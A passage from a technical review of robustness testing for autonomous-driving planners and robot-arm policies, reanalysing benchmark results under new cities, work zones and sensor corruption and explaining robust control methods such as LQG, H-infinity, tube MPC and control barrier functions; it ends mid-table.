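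Shortcuts do not explain every failure. In the training scenarios the car can always get past an obstacle, so the planners had no examples of stopping at a blocked road and waiting for it to clear. When TransFuser++ detects a vehicle across the road and plans to drive on, it may not have learned to wait. Varying the cones and signs in the training data could remove a shortcut, but teaching the planner to wait would require data that includes blocked roads.

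Gerstenecker and colleagues also ran a rule-based expert, PDMLite-F2D, whose success rate fell only from 97.0 to 95.3 per cent. They had extended PDM-Lite specifically to solve the new scenarios, so the result shows that the scenarios are solvable but is not evidence that rules generalise better than learning. They also caution that good results in CARLA would not be enough to establish robustness on real roads.

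### New cities

Canevaro and colleagues varied the whole city rather than a single object in the scene. They built 1,182 scenarios, 1,002 from Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen and Berlin and 180 from San Francisco. Drones recorded the traffic from above, so the scenarios include road users that a parked van would have hidden from a car's sensors. In each scenario, the planner took the place of one recorded car.

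The researchers had to change nuPlan's scoring. Under the standard thresholds, the human drivers' trajectories scored only about 65, mainly because the simulator counted safe manoeuvres in shared spaces as violations. The new thresholds let a car go 3 metres beyond the drivable area instead of 0.3, and reduce the required time to collision from 1 second to 0.5. The human trajectories then scored 90.71. The planners' scores in the new cities are therefore not strictly comparable with their scores on the standard set, and the looser thresholds probably make the drops in score look smaller.

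With non-reactive traffic, CaRL scored 72.57, PDM-Closed 48.07, Diffusion Planner 37.49, PLUTO 36.74 and PlanTF 34.00. On the standard set, all five scored between 84 and 94. The lowest single-city scores were PLUTO's 11.94 in Sindelfingen and Diffusion Planner's 21.50 in Munich.

CaRL outscores PDM-Closed mostly because it covers more distance. Both planners avoided at-fault collisions in 89.25 per cent of scenarios, but CaRL covered 83 per cent of the human driver's distance, compared with 50 per cent for PDM-Closed. With reactive traffic, CaRL was less safe, with at-fault collisions in about 16 per cent of scenarios against 10 per cent for PDM-Closed, but it still scored higher, at 70.27 against 49.95.

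This pattern fits CaRL's reward. Jaeger and colleagues define the reward at time step t as

r(t) = RC(t) · p₁(t) · p₂(t) · … − T

RC(t) is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each p(t) is 1 but drops when the car breaks a softer rule, such as the speed limit. A serious infraction, such as a collision, ends the episode, so the planner can earn nothing more. T is an additional penalty for some of these infractions. A car that waits earns almost nothing from this formula, although the nuPlan version adds a small constant bonus for every step. The researchers designed the reward so that maximising it also maximises the benchmark's score.

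CaRL was thus trained on something close to the score the test uses to rank it. That cannot be the whole explanation, because PDM-Closed also selects its trajectories with a cost function similar to the nuPlan score, yet it lost almost half its points. Canevaro and colleagues point to CaRL's practice at recovering from mistakes and its training with both reactive and non-reactive traffic.

The size of CaRL's lead over PDM-Closed also depends heavily on one city. Sindelfingen supplies 490 of the 1,182 scenarios, and there CaRL scored 73.51 and PDM-Closed 27.22. Across the other four cities, weighted by number of scenarios, CaRL averages 71.9 and PDM-Closed 62.8, so excluding Sindelfingen reduces the lead from 24.5 points to 9.1. In Munich, the two score almost the same, at 57.59 and 57.02.

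### Do noise and unfamiliar places compound?

The same study repeated the previous section's noise test in the new cities. Canevaro and colleagues conclude that noise "compounds the generalization challenge non-additively". If that were right, noise should lower scores more in the new cities than on the standard set. The table shows each planner's loss under strong correlated noise with non-reactive traffic, in points and as a share of its noise-free score.

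| Planner | Loss on the standard set | Loss in the new cities |
|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 6.8 points (7%) | 3.9 points (5%) |
| PDM-Closed | 22.4 points (24%) | 7.1 points (15%) |
| PLUTO | 29.5 points (32%) | 7.0 points (19%) |
| Diffusion Planner | 37.0 points (41%) | 7.5 points (20%) |
| PlanTF | 41.6 points (49%) | 10.9 points (32%) |

Noise lowered every planner's score less in the new cities than on the standard set, both in points and in proportion. The same is true with reactive traffic. PlanTF, for example, kept 51 per cent of its score under noise on the standard set. In the new cities it scored 23.07 under noise. It would have scored 17.2 if it had kept the same proportion there, and less if the effects of noise and unfamiliar cities had compounded.

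CaRL's lead over PDM-Closed was largest when noise and new cities were combined, as the researchers state, but most of that lead was there without noise. In the new cities, CaRL led by 24.5 points without noise and 27.7 points with it.

These figures do not show that noise is less dangerous in unfamiliar places. Planners scored zero even without noise in many more scenarios in the new cities, and noise cannot lower a score of zero. The altered thresholds also affect the comparison, because a car that drifts one metre off the road gets a zero on the standard set but not in the new cities. Most of the planners also covered only about half the human's distance or less, and a steering error moves a slow car sideways less than a fast one. A fair test would use the same thresholds on both sets and count only the scenarios that a planner had completed without noise.

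### Work zones

In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) tested planners in road works, which also cause trouble for commercial driverless fleets. They converted dashcam videos into nuPlan scenarios. A single camera cannot show how large or far away things are, so they recovered the scale by matching each video with Google Street View images whose locations were known. They took the road map from OpenStreetMap. They then replayed each human drive in the simulator and kept the scenes in which it scored above 90, assuming that a low score for an uneventful drive usually meant a reconstruction error. This left 2,201 scenes from 17 US cities.

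They also changed the definition of the drivable area. Normally, nuPlan counts every mapped lane as drivable, but in a work zone the cones may close one lane and direct cars into another. The researchers therefore counted only the lane segments near the human driver's route.

With non-reactive traffic, PLUTO scored 57.5 and PDM-Closed 53.0, while Diffusion Planner scored 24.0 and PlanTF 17.7. Diffusion Planner collided in 51.8 per cent of scenes and PDM-Closed in 2.2 per cent. PLUTO's score fell to 32.7 without its layer of traffic rules. The two versions of PLUTO differ mainly in that layer, so comparing them gives better evidence for the value of rules than comparing unrelated planners.

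Even the best planners scored poorly by nuPlan's usual standards, mainly because of the layout of the work zones. Removing all moving traffic raised PLUTO's score only to 62.2 and PDM-Closed's to 56.4. When the scoring again counted every mapped lane as drivable, PLUTO's score rose to 68.8, and the share of scenes in which it left the drivable area fell from 17.8 to 1.2 per cent. So PLUTO often stayed in a mapped lane that the human driver had avoided. It receives the lane centrelines as an input, which helps on ordinary roads but not when cones lead traffic away from them.

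Ghosh and colleagues found that PlanTF improved when it was trained on work-zone scenes from more cities. With all 17 cities, it roughly matched Diffusion Planner, which had seen no work-zone scenes from this dataset, but it still scored less than half as high as the rule-based planner PDM-Closed. In *WorkIng*, Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) also found that work-zone training data helped. Real recordings contributed most to performance, and simulated ones improved it further. They evaluated planning by comparing predicted trajectories with a recorded drive, so those results do not show how a car would behave in closed loop.

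### Why the two rankings differ

A learned planner won clearly in the new cities, while planners with rules won in the work zones. These results may not conflict, because Ghosh and colleagues did not test CaRL or any other planner trained by reinforcement learning. The following table shows the scores with non-reactive traffic for the planners in both tests and CaRL. The middle column is the weighted average without Sindelfingen.

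| Planner | New cities | New cities without Sindelfingen | Work zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 72.6 | 71.9 | not tested |
| PDM-Closed | 48.1 | 62.8 | 53.0 |
| PLUTO, with rules | 36.7 | 54.5 | 57.5 |
| PlanTF | 34.0 | 37.7 | 17.7 |
| Diffusion Planner | 37.5 | 29.2 | 24.0 |

PDM-Closed beats PlanTF and Diffusion Planner in all three columns. PLUTO beats both of them in the work zones, and also in the new cities if Sindelfingen, by far its weakest city, is excluded. The weakness in both studies therefore appears to be specific to planners that only imitate, rather than common to learned planners in general.

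With reactive traffic, the comparison in the new cities is less clear. PLUTO rises to 63.03, while PDM-Closed, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner all score about 49 to 50. Diffusion Planner still has far more collisions than PDM-Closed, but it covers more distance, which roughly offsets the collisions in its score.

The scoring rules may also have influenced the rankings. In the new cities, a car could go well outside its lane without a penalty, which helps a planner that drives around obstacles, but in the work zones doing so could reduce its score for a scene to zero. The selection of scenes could also have helped the planners that use rules, because the researchers kept only work zones in which the human drive had met nuPlan's ordinary standards. Scenes that required hard braking or driving on the opposite side of the road were therefore more likely to be excluded. Running CaRL on the 2,201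 work-zone scenes would show whether its lead extends to temporary road layouts.

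## Noisy, missing and altered sensor data

The nuPlan tests gave every planner the exact positions of the road users around it. A real car has to estimate these positions from camera images and laser measurements, which weather, dirt and faults can corrupt. The resulting error passes through detection and prediction before it affects the planned path, and each stage can enlarge it or make it irrelevant.

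### From the sensor to the path

Fog scatters lidar pulses. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, model this by keeping each measured point at distance d with probability e^(−αd), where α sets the density of the fog. If half the points remain at 20 metres, a quarter remain at 40 metres and 3 per cent at 100 metres, so distant vehicles disappear first. The model also adds false points near the sensor, where particles in the air reflect the pulse.

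Glare or a raindrop spoils part of a camera image, while a failed camera leaves a whole sector of the surroundings unseen unless another sensor covers it. After a calibration shift, the detector may still find every object but put it in the wrong place. If a lidar turns by one degree on its mount, a parked car 50 metres ahead appears 87 centimetres to one side, possibly in the vehicle's own lane.

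Prediction can enlarge such errors. Suppose an error shifts a car's detected position forward by half a metre between two frames a tenth of a second apart. Dividing distance by time adds a false 5 metres per second to the car's estimated speed, which makes a three-second forecast wrong by 15 metres. Tracking software smooths out these jumps over several frames, but this also delays its response to real movements.

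Late data can make the steering unstable even if every measurement is accurate. With e(k) again as the car's offset from the lane centre, suppose the controller removes half of the offset it measured d steps earlier:

e(k+1) = e(k) − 0.5·e(k−d)

With no delay (d = 0), a steady offset of 20 centimetres halves at every step. With d = 3, the car keeps correcting an offset it no longer has. It swings 25 centimetres to the other side, then 30 centimetres back, and the swings keep growing. A controller that removes only a tenth of the offset per step remains stable with the same delay, but corrects real disturbances more slowly.

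### Why the place of an error matters

Standard detection scores penalise a missed parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as much as a missed car 10 metres straight ahead. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, instead calculate how hard the vehicle would have to brake. For an object ahead that moves at constant speed, the required deceleration is

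a = v² / (2·(R − v·t))

where v is the closing speed, R the distance and t the delay between sensing and braking, which they set to 0.3 seconds. A car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 15 metres per second must brake at 2.5 m/s² if it detects the obstacle at 50 metres. If the detector misses the obstacle for one second, the figure rises to 3.7, and after two seconds it is 7.3. After two and a half seconds it is 14, which is more than the 10 m/s² that the researchers take as the limit of the brakes. If the obstacle stood in a lane the car never enters, the same miss would require no braking at all.

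A false detection can also be harmful. In one recording, a tracker reported a non-existent object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. Braking for it would have been gentle at any moment but would have slowed the vehicle by 7.2 metres per second in total. On two large driving datasets, 65 to 93 per cent of perception errors fell below the researchers' thresholds for a critical error. The researchers' method includes no planner that could react to errors, so they intend it for finding errors worth examining.

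### Corrupted sensors on a real car

Benchmarks for 3D object detection such as 3D-Corruptions-AD (2023) and MultiCorrupt (2024) used only recordings to measure how corrupted sensor data affects detection. Lambertenghi and colleagues took corruptions from both and added others, for a total of 72. They first applied the corruptions to recordings, then applied those that ran fast enough to the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat driving at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars.

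One of the two driving systems tested detects objects with lidar and plans a path around them. The table shows the lowest share of its normal detections that this system still made on the recording at any of three strengths of corruption, and compares that share with the outcome on the road.

| Lidar corruption | Detections kept, worst case | Outcome on the street |
|---|---|---|
| Random loss of points | 65% | Completed at the highest strength |
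| Narrowed field of view | 23% | Completed one run, collided in two |
| Misalignment | 79% | Failed at all three strengths |
| Impulse noise | 95% | Failed at all three strengths |

In the runs that the car completed, the detector kept at least 94 per cent of its detections of vehicles within 5 metres. But a share averaged over a recording doesn't show brief gaps in detection. The researchers saw vehicles disappear and reappear in the detector's output from one frame to the next, and they think even brief gaps can cause a collision or keep the planner from settling on a path.

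The other system is a neural network that turns a camera image directly into a steering command. On the recording, artificial raindrops changed its commands more (mean squared error 0.80) than a blur resembling frosted glass did (0.23). Even so, the car completed the route with the strongest raindrops but oversteered off course at the three highest levels of blur.

Artificial raindrops were also a poor guide to the effect of real ones. The same network failed in all three runs with real raindrops. It also collided in all three runs in sun glare, whereas a version trained on corrupted images completed every run. The real-weather tests used a longer route, which may explain some of the difference between the artificial and real results.

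Across all corruptions, the rank correlation between error on the recording and failure on the road was 0.56 for the camera system and 0.40 for the lidar system. None of the five camera corruptions with the largest error on the recording was among the five with the highest failure rate on the road. However, the study covered one street and reports only one outcome for each strength of a corruption, so some of the differences may be due to chance. For example, the milder of two ways of thinning out the lidar points caused two collisions, while the more severe one caused none.

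Earlier evidence was more favourable to detection scores. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that ordinary detection scores predicted closed-loop driving better than planner-based scores did. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) had proposed such planner-based scores, which measure how much detections change the planner's output. The 2023 result concerns the general quality of detectors, whereas the Passat tests compared different corruptions of the same system. A better detector may improve driving on average even if its score doesn't predict which fault will cause a crash.

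The planner also limits the benefit of better detection. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), two planners received the true positions of objects in camera view, as if detection were perfect. PDM-Closed succeeded in 89.7 per cent of simulated driving events, but Diffusion Planner succeeded in only 56.8 per cent.

### What open-loop scores miss

If noise moves a planned path from one metre left of the recorded path to one metre right of it, the plan shifts by two metres but its average error is still one metre. A car driving in closed loop would swerve if it received these two plans alternately.

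In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model that outputs a trajectory and a written explanation. They applied noise, fog, darkness and brightness to the images from 1,996 recorded scenes. The heaviest noise raised the average distance between the planned and recorded trajectories only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres. Yet they report that 70.6 per cent of the planned trajectories shifted by more than 5 metres, which they consider enough to cross several lanes at highway speed.

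That interpretation doesn't fit their definition. They measure the shift as the norm of the difference between two whole trajectories of 64 points:

D = √(g₁² + g₂² + … + g₆₄²)

where each g is the gap between the two trajectories at one point. If every gap is 0.63 metres, D is already 5 metres. The reported averages confirm that D cannot be an ordinary distance between paths. Two plans that lie on average 2.0 and 2.1 metres from the recorded path can be at most 4.1 metres apart on average, but the mean of D over all conditions was about 10 metres. The noise thus typically moved the plans by more than about 60 centimetres, with possibly larger gaps at the far end. This could matter beside a parked car, but it is far from a jump across several lanes.

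Some changes in the explanations were more worrying. In one example, the model's original reason for keeping a distance was the vehicle ahead, but after corruption its explanation was that no road user needed attention. An open-loop test does not simulate what happens next, so it cannot show whether the car would have closed the gap.

*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) found that scoring planners by their distance from recorded trajectories can be misleading. Under sensor corruption, the planners UniAD and VAD stayed fairly close to those trajectories but did badly on collision measures. Among planners built on language models, those that reason in several steps coped less well with the corruption, perhaps because an early misreading carries over into later steps.

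### Five visual factors, singly and together

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) varied five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time of day, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They used VISTA, a simulator that re-renders recordings of real drives from the simulated car's position. For each configuration, a policy drove 100 episodes in familiar conditions and 100 in changed ones. Each episode lasted up to 200 steps, or 6.7 seconds, and counted as a success if the car reached the end of it.

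The policies compute driving commands directly from camera images. The researchers trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. They also gave a transformer the outputs of DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2, which are large image networks pretrained on general data. Some versions used 16 frames instead of one. Most training took place on dry rural roads on summer days.

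Changing from rural to urban scenes lowered success by 31.2 per cent on average, and changing from day to night by 31.0 per cent. Success fell by 10.3 per cent when animals replaced cars and by 6.9 per cent in rain. The paper's abstract describes the first two as the largest single drops, but its results include an 84.6 per cent drop from autumn to spring and a 67.4 per cent drop from night to day. These two figures come from different policies, trained in autumn and at night respectively, and are not directly comparable with the others.

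The effects of individual changes did not simply add up when the changes were combined. The urban scene and darkness each lowered success by about 31 per cent, so if they acted independently, both together would lower it by about 52 per cent. The measured drop was 28.6 per cent, less than for either change alone. By contrast, going from spring to summer and from day to night together lowered success by 81.0 per cent.

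Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting at night may restore some useful edges in the image. However, the policy with BLIP-2 succeeded in 60.6 per cent of city episodes on a dry day, 84.8 per cent at night and 80.7 per cent in daytime rain, and rain is unlikely to make city driving easier. Another possible explanation is that the recordings come from different streets and the dry daytime ones were harder. Fail2Drive avoids this problem by using paired routes.

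Pretraining made the largest difference. With three factors changed, the policy with BLIP-2 succeeded in 89.8 per cent of episodes, while the success rate of the best single-frame policy without pretraining fell from 100 to 49.4 per cent. However, BLIP-2 took 2.4 seconds per image, and a car at 15 metres per second travels 35 metres in that time. DINO took about 40 milliseconds, and the policy using it had an average success rate of 84.0 per cent in changed conditions.

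### What breaks a robot arm's policy

A vision-language-action policy maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms, many such policies succeed more than 90 per cent of the time, but the test scenes are almost identical to the training scenes. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven aspects of these tasks and tested ten policies, four of them versions of OpenVLA. The table gives the fall in success rate in percentage points.

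| Change | Average fall | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 62.1 | 19.1 | 90.9 |
| Robot starting pose | 60.1 | 44.9 | 87.6 |
| Image noise | 39.8 | 9.7 | 70.3 |
| Object layout | 29.7 | 15.2 | 60.9 |
| Lighting | 29.6 | 6.0 | 72.1 |
| Wording | 25.3 | 14.0 | 49.7 |
| Background | 23.1 | 2.8 | 64.6 |

Some camera positions were up to twice as far from the scene or 15 to 75 degrees around it, though the researchers call the changes modest. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped considerably. Under camera changes, OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7 per cent with the wrist camera, and a version without it scored 16.8 per cent. When the researchers blacked out only the external camera, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of trials, but they almost never succeeded with both cameras blacked out.

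OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks with no instruction, so the small effect of wording does not show that the policies understood the new sentences. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, because the arm often still went for the original object.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found the same reliance on memorised movements. Policies reached for a bottle of salad dressing after the researchers had removed it, and carried out the usual task when the instruction was a string of random letters. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, and the newer π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4 units. *LIBERO-Plus* reported a smaller average fall of 30 points for layout changes, but that category also includes scenes with extra objects, which several policies handled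 well, so the average hides how much displacement matters.

Fei and colleagues also tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT. Their measure of interaction is negative exactly when

s(both) · s(none) < s(first) · s(second)

where s is the success rate under the changes named. OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1 per cent without changes, 76.7 with noise and 77.1 with a new layout, so independent effects would leave 60.9 per cent under both. The measured interactions were consistently negative, which means that success under two changes was lower than independence would predict.

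Newer policies score higher. In the 2025 comparison, the best policy not trained on changed scenes scored 69.6 per cent overall on the 10,030 *LIBERO-Plus* variants. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.03 per cent for a policy with no additional training for the variants, which scored 96.75 per cent on ordinary LIBERO. *ΔWAM* (2026) reaches 87.8 per cent, and 96.2 per cent with changed starting poses, against 46.2 per cent for the best policy in the 2025 comparison. ΔWAM still has difficulty with viewpoint shifts and large rearrangements of the scene. All these results come from simulation.

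### Random noise and the worst case

Fog and sensor noise do not aim at a planner's weaknesses, whereas an attacker can choose a change because it does the most harm. The difference in effect can be very large. For small changes, a network's steering output shifts by approximately

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where δᵢ is the change in the i-th input value and gᵢ is the output's sensitivity to it. Suppose no input value changes by more than ε, and all sensitivities have the same size g. If every change is +ε or −ε at random, most of the terms cancel, and the typical shift is εg√n. If every change has the most harmful sign, nothing cancels and the shift is εgn, which is √n times as large. A colour image of 800 by 264 pixels, the input size of the Passat's steering network, has 633,600 values, so the ratio is about 800. Real networks are not linear and their sensitivities differ, but this calculation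 shows why a planner can tolerate heavy random noise and still fail under a faint, deliberately chosen change.

If 1,000 trials with random noise produce no failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that such noise causes failure in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of cases. Harmful inputs may still exist, and more random trials would not rule them out. An attacker may find these inputs by searching for them deliberately.

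Averages can hide large errors even without an attacker. In tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues, a white-balance change caused a typical steering-wheel error of no more than 10 degrees at any strength, but the error in the worst frame was 61 degrees. Priyadershi and Frtunikj measured only natural degradation, so their figures set no upper limit on the harm that deliberately computed changes could do. They left such changes to future work, but they cite ADvLM, an earlier study in which these changes misled driving models based on language models.

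## Controllers that guarantee safety against a bounded disturbance

A proof can sometimes rule out harm from rare disturbances that random tests could miss. In robust control, an engineer states a limit on the disturbance and designs a controller whose behaviour stays acceptable for every disturbance within that limit. All robust control methods build on ordinary feedback.

### What feedback leaves behind

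Let x(k) be a car's distance from the lane centre in metres, u(k) the sideways movement the controller commands in one step, and w(k) the movement that the wind adds:

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

A proportional controller removes a fixed share of the offset, say half, so u(k) = −0.5·x(k). If the wind adds 0.1 metres at every step, the offset settles at 0.2 metres, where the correction balances the wind. The controller acts only when there is an offset, so a constant wind always leaves one.

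A higher gain reduces the offset but requires stronger commands. In a University of Alberta cruise-control tutorial, a gain of 10,000 nearly eliminates the steady speed error, but the simulated car accelerates from 0 to 10 metres per second in less than half a second, which no ordinary car can do.

Integral action removes the offset without a high gain. The controller adds up all past offsets in a sum s(k) and uses the sum as well:

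u(k) = −0.5·x(k) − 0.1·s(k)

The sum and the correction keep changing while any offset remains. Under the same wind, the offset peaks at about 17 centimetres and is below 1 centimetre after twelve steps. Cruise control uses this method to hold a car's speed on a slope. The method's best-known problem, covered in *Cruise control*, a worked example from the python-control software library, is that the sum keeps growing even when the throttle is fully open and the engine can do no more. The car then overshoots its set speed when the road levels out. Designers therefore add windup protection, which stops the sum from growing while the throttle is fully open.

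Integral action can eliminate the offset caused by a constant disturbance, but it can increase the offset when the disturbance changes. Suppose the wind blows from one side until the offset has vanished and then reverses at the same strength. The stored correction now pushes the car the same way as the wind, and the offset reaches 33 centimetres. With the proportional controller alone, it never exceeds 20 centimetres. So if an engineer knows only that the wind adds at most 0.1 metres per step, the proportional controller gives a smaller worst-case offset.

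### An optimal controller with no safety margin

The LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) regulator is a classic optimal controller. It estimates the machine's state from noisy measurements with a Kalman filter and computes the commands that minimise a weighted sum of squared errors and squared commands. Control theorists already knew that this feedback tolerates large model errors if it uses the true state instead of an estimate. The loop then stays stable if the actuator's actual strength differs from the modelled strength by less than a factor of two.

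*Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no guaranteed stability margins remain when the controller has to use an estimate of the state.

He proved this with an unstable machine that has two state variables, one command and one measurement. The designer chooses q, the penalty on errors relative to commands, and σ, the intensity of the disturbance noise that the filter assumes. These choices determine the feedback gain f = 2 + √(4 + q) and the filter gain d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If m is the actuator's true strength divided by its modelled strength, the loop can be stable only if both of these conditions hold:

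d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)·d·f > 0

1 + (1 − m)·d·f > 0

With q = σ = 60, both gains are 10, and m must lie between 0.92 and 1.01. An actuator just over 1 per cent stronger than its model makes the optimal controller unstable. Increasing q and σ can make the margin arbitrarily small, and Doyle remarks that engineers had often thought such choices made a design less sensitive.

The LQG regulator is optimal for random noise that does not depend on the controller's commands. An error in the assumed actuator strength is different because its effect grows with the size of the command. Doyle concluded that designers have to test the stability margins of each LQG design individually.

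### H-infinity control

H-infinity control minimises the worst-case amplification of disturbances. Let w be all disturbances over time, and let z be everything the designer wants to keep small, such as the offset and the steering effort. The size of a signal is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The H-infinity norm of the loop is the largest ratio of the size of z to the size of w. In lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), the task is to find a stabilising controller that minimises this norm.

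The designer supplies a linear model and a target γ for the norm. According to *State-space solutions to standard H2 and H∞ control problems*, a controller that meets the target exists only if two matrix equations, called Riccati equations, have suitable solutions and the largest eigenvalue of the solutions' product is below γ². Before operation, the designer can lower γ until these conditions fail. The finished controller needs only as many internal variables as the model has, so it takes little computation to run.

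In the example with a gain of 0.5, the norm from wind to offset is 2. A constant wind produces an offset twice its own size, and no other pattern of wind produces a larger offset relative to its size. The norm also gives the margin that LQG lacks. If a model error adds a movement of δ·x(k) at each step, the loop becomes x(k+1) = (0.5 + δ)·x(k), which is stable whenever δ is between −0.5 and 0.5. In general, a loop with norm γ stays stable under any stable unmodelled effect whose norm is below 1/γ.

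However, the norm is a poor way to enforce a lane limit. A wind of 0.1 metres per step for 100 steps has size 1, so the norm guarantees only that the offsets together have size 2 or less. That would allow a single offset of 2 metres, although the real offset never exceeds 0.2 metres.

### Tube model predictive control

At each step, model predictive control computes the best sequence of commands for the next N steps that respects all the limits. It executes the first command, measures again and repeats the calculation. The best plan often runs right along a limit, for example when a car passes a parked van, so even a slight disturbance can push the car across that limit.

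Planning separately for every possible disturbance would solve this but takes too much computation. Raković (2016), in *Robust Model Predictive Control*, uses the same one-line system with disturbances between −1 and 1. Even if only the two extremes count, there are 16 possible sequences over four steps and more than a million over twenty. Planning a single fixed sequence of commands for all cases takes little computation, but it ignores that the controller will react later, so the predicted range widens by 1 in both directions at every step.

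Mayne, Seron and Raković published a practical compromise in 2005. For the car in the wind, with w between −0.1 and 0.1, a correction gain of 0.5 and a lane limit of 1.0, it works as follows:

1. The computer plans a path z(k) as if there were no wind, so z(k+1) = z(k) + v(k), where v(k) is the planned command.
2. The controller corrects the car's deviation from the plan, e(k) = x(k) − z(k), by commanding u(k) = v(k) − 0.5·e(k). Subtracting the plan from the real motion gives e(k+1) = 0.5·e(k) + w(k).
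3. The deviation can therefore never exceed 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.2. The band of 0.2 on either side of the plan is the tube.
4. The plan has to leave room for the tube, so its lane limit is 0.8. Corrections can use up to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the command, so a command limit of 0.5 becomes 0.4 for the plan.
5. The computer finds the best plan within these tighter limits. The plan must end in a region where a simple controller could stay within the limits forever, and it may start anywhere within 0.2 of the car's measured position.

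If a valid plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step, and the car never crosses 1.0 as long as the wind stays within its bound. The optimisation is a quadratic programme, a standard type of problem, and takes about as much computation as ordinary model predictive control.

For a machine with several state variables, the bound on the disturbance is a set W, and the tube is a sum of sets. *System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC* (2021) gives it as

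Ω = W ⊕ (A + BK)W ⊕ (A + BK)²W ⊕ …

where A + BK is the matrix that carries the deviation from one step to the next, and ⊕ adds every element of one set to every element of another. In the car example this matrix is the number 0.5, and the sum is the series in step 3.

An earlier version by Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa tightens the limits gradually, because a deviation takes time to build up. For the car, the plan's limit would be 1.0 at the first point, then 0.9, 0.85 and 0.825, approaching 0.8. Zanon and Gros (2021) proved in *On the Similarity Between Two Popular Tube MPC Formulations* that the earlier version permits every motion the 2005 version does, and sometimes permits others. In their simulation, the earlier version began with the strongest available command, which the 2005 version could not use.

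The tube can take up much of the permitted range. Raković and Mayne (2005), in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, optimised the correction to keep the tube small. Their example is an object with a position and a velocity, and a disturbance of up to 0.5 on each. Their published gains imply that the plan's limits halve, from 1.85 to 0.925 for position and from 2 to 1 for velocity, while its command limit falls from 2.4 to about 1.5.

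The tube also becomes too narrow if the wind exceeds its assumed bound. If w can reach 0.3, the deviation can reach 0.6, and a car whose plan runs at 0.8 can end up at 1.4. The optimisation may fail before the car gets that far. A single gust of 0.3 takes the car from 0.8 to 1.1, and no permitted starting point for a new plan lies within 0.2 of 1.1. The optimisation then has no solution, and the software needs a backup.

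### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function protects a limit without planning ahead. The designer chooses a function h of the machine's state that is positive or zero when the machine is safe, such as the distance to the car ahead minus the minimum safe distance. The controller must then satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

With α = 0.1 per second, h may shrink by at most 1 metre per second when it is 10 metres, and by at most 0.1 metres per second when it is 1 metre. When h is zero it cannot shrink at all, so a machine that starts safe stays safe if the model is exact.

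*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) uses this condition as a filter. The filter passes on the planner's command unchanged if it satisfies the condition, and otherwise substitutes the nearest command that does. For a vehicle following another, the filter takes the lower of the planner's acceleration and the highest safe acceleration. This takes almost no computing time, and the planner can be a neural network with no safety guarantee of its own.

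Finding a suitable h is the difficult part. For a pendulum balancing upright, Alan and colleagues show that a tilted ellipse of permitted angles and speeds works, but a simple ellipse doesn't because its edge has points where no torque can change h. The guarantee also covers only what h contains, so the filter will not brake for a vehicle that the perception software misses.

Now suppose the actuator adds an error of up to δ to each command, and let g be the change in h's rate per unit of command. The error can lower the rate by |g|·δ, so the robust version of the filter demands more from the command:

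intended rate of change of h ≥ −α·h + g²/ε

Subtracting the worst error gives

actual rate of change of h ≥ −α·h + g²/ε − |g|·δ ≥ −α·h − ε·δ²/4

The last step holds because g²/ε − |g|·δ + ε·δ²/4 is the square of |g|/√ε − δ·√ε/2, which cannot be negative. If h has fallen to −ε·δ²/(4α), the right-hand side is zero and h cannot fall further. The disturbance may therefore push the machine past the original limit, but only by an amount that depends on δ, a property called input-to-state safety. A smaller ε reduces this amount and makes the machine's behaviour more conservative.

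### A truck that braked too late

Alan and colleagues tested the filter on a heavy truck, without its trailer, that followed another vehicle at 16 metres per second. The lead vehicle then braked hard. A person steered the truck, and the researchers fed its controller a recording of the lead vehicle's motion to make the runs comparable.

In a simulation without disturbances, the plain filter kept the truck at a safe distance. The real truck repeatedly came too close because its actual acceleration lagged behind the commanded one. An earlier study of the same problem, *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021), had found this kind of failure in a detailed simulation. The difference between commanded and actual acceleration peaked at about 4 m/s², so Alan and colleagues set δ to 4.5 m/s² and switched to the robust filter. They let ε vary with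 h as ε₀·e^(λh), which makes the filter more cautious as the truck gets closer if λ is above zero.

They made three runs with each of nine settings, six of which appear in the table. Negative values of h mean the truck was closer than the safe distance. The last column gives the increase in the normal following distance, which was meant to be 25 metres.

| ε₀ | λ | Guaranteed minimum of h | Lowest h in the tests | Extra following distance |
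|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.50 m | 22.09 m | 25.43 m |
| 4 | 0 | −202.50 m | 1.02 m | 4.69 m |
| 5 | 0 | −253.13 m | −0.45 m | 3.54 m |
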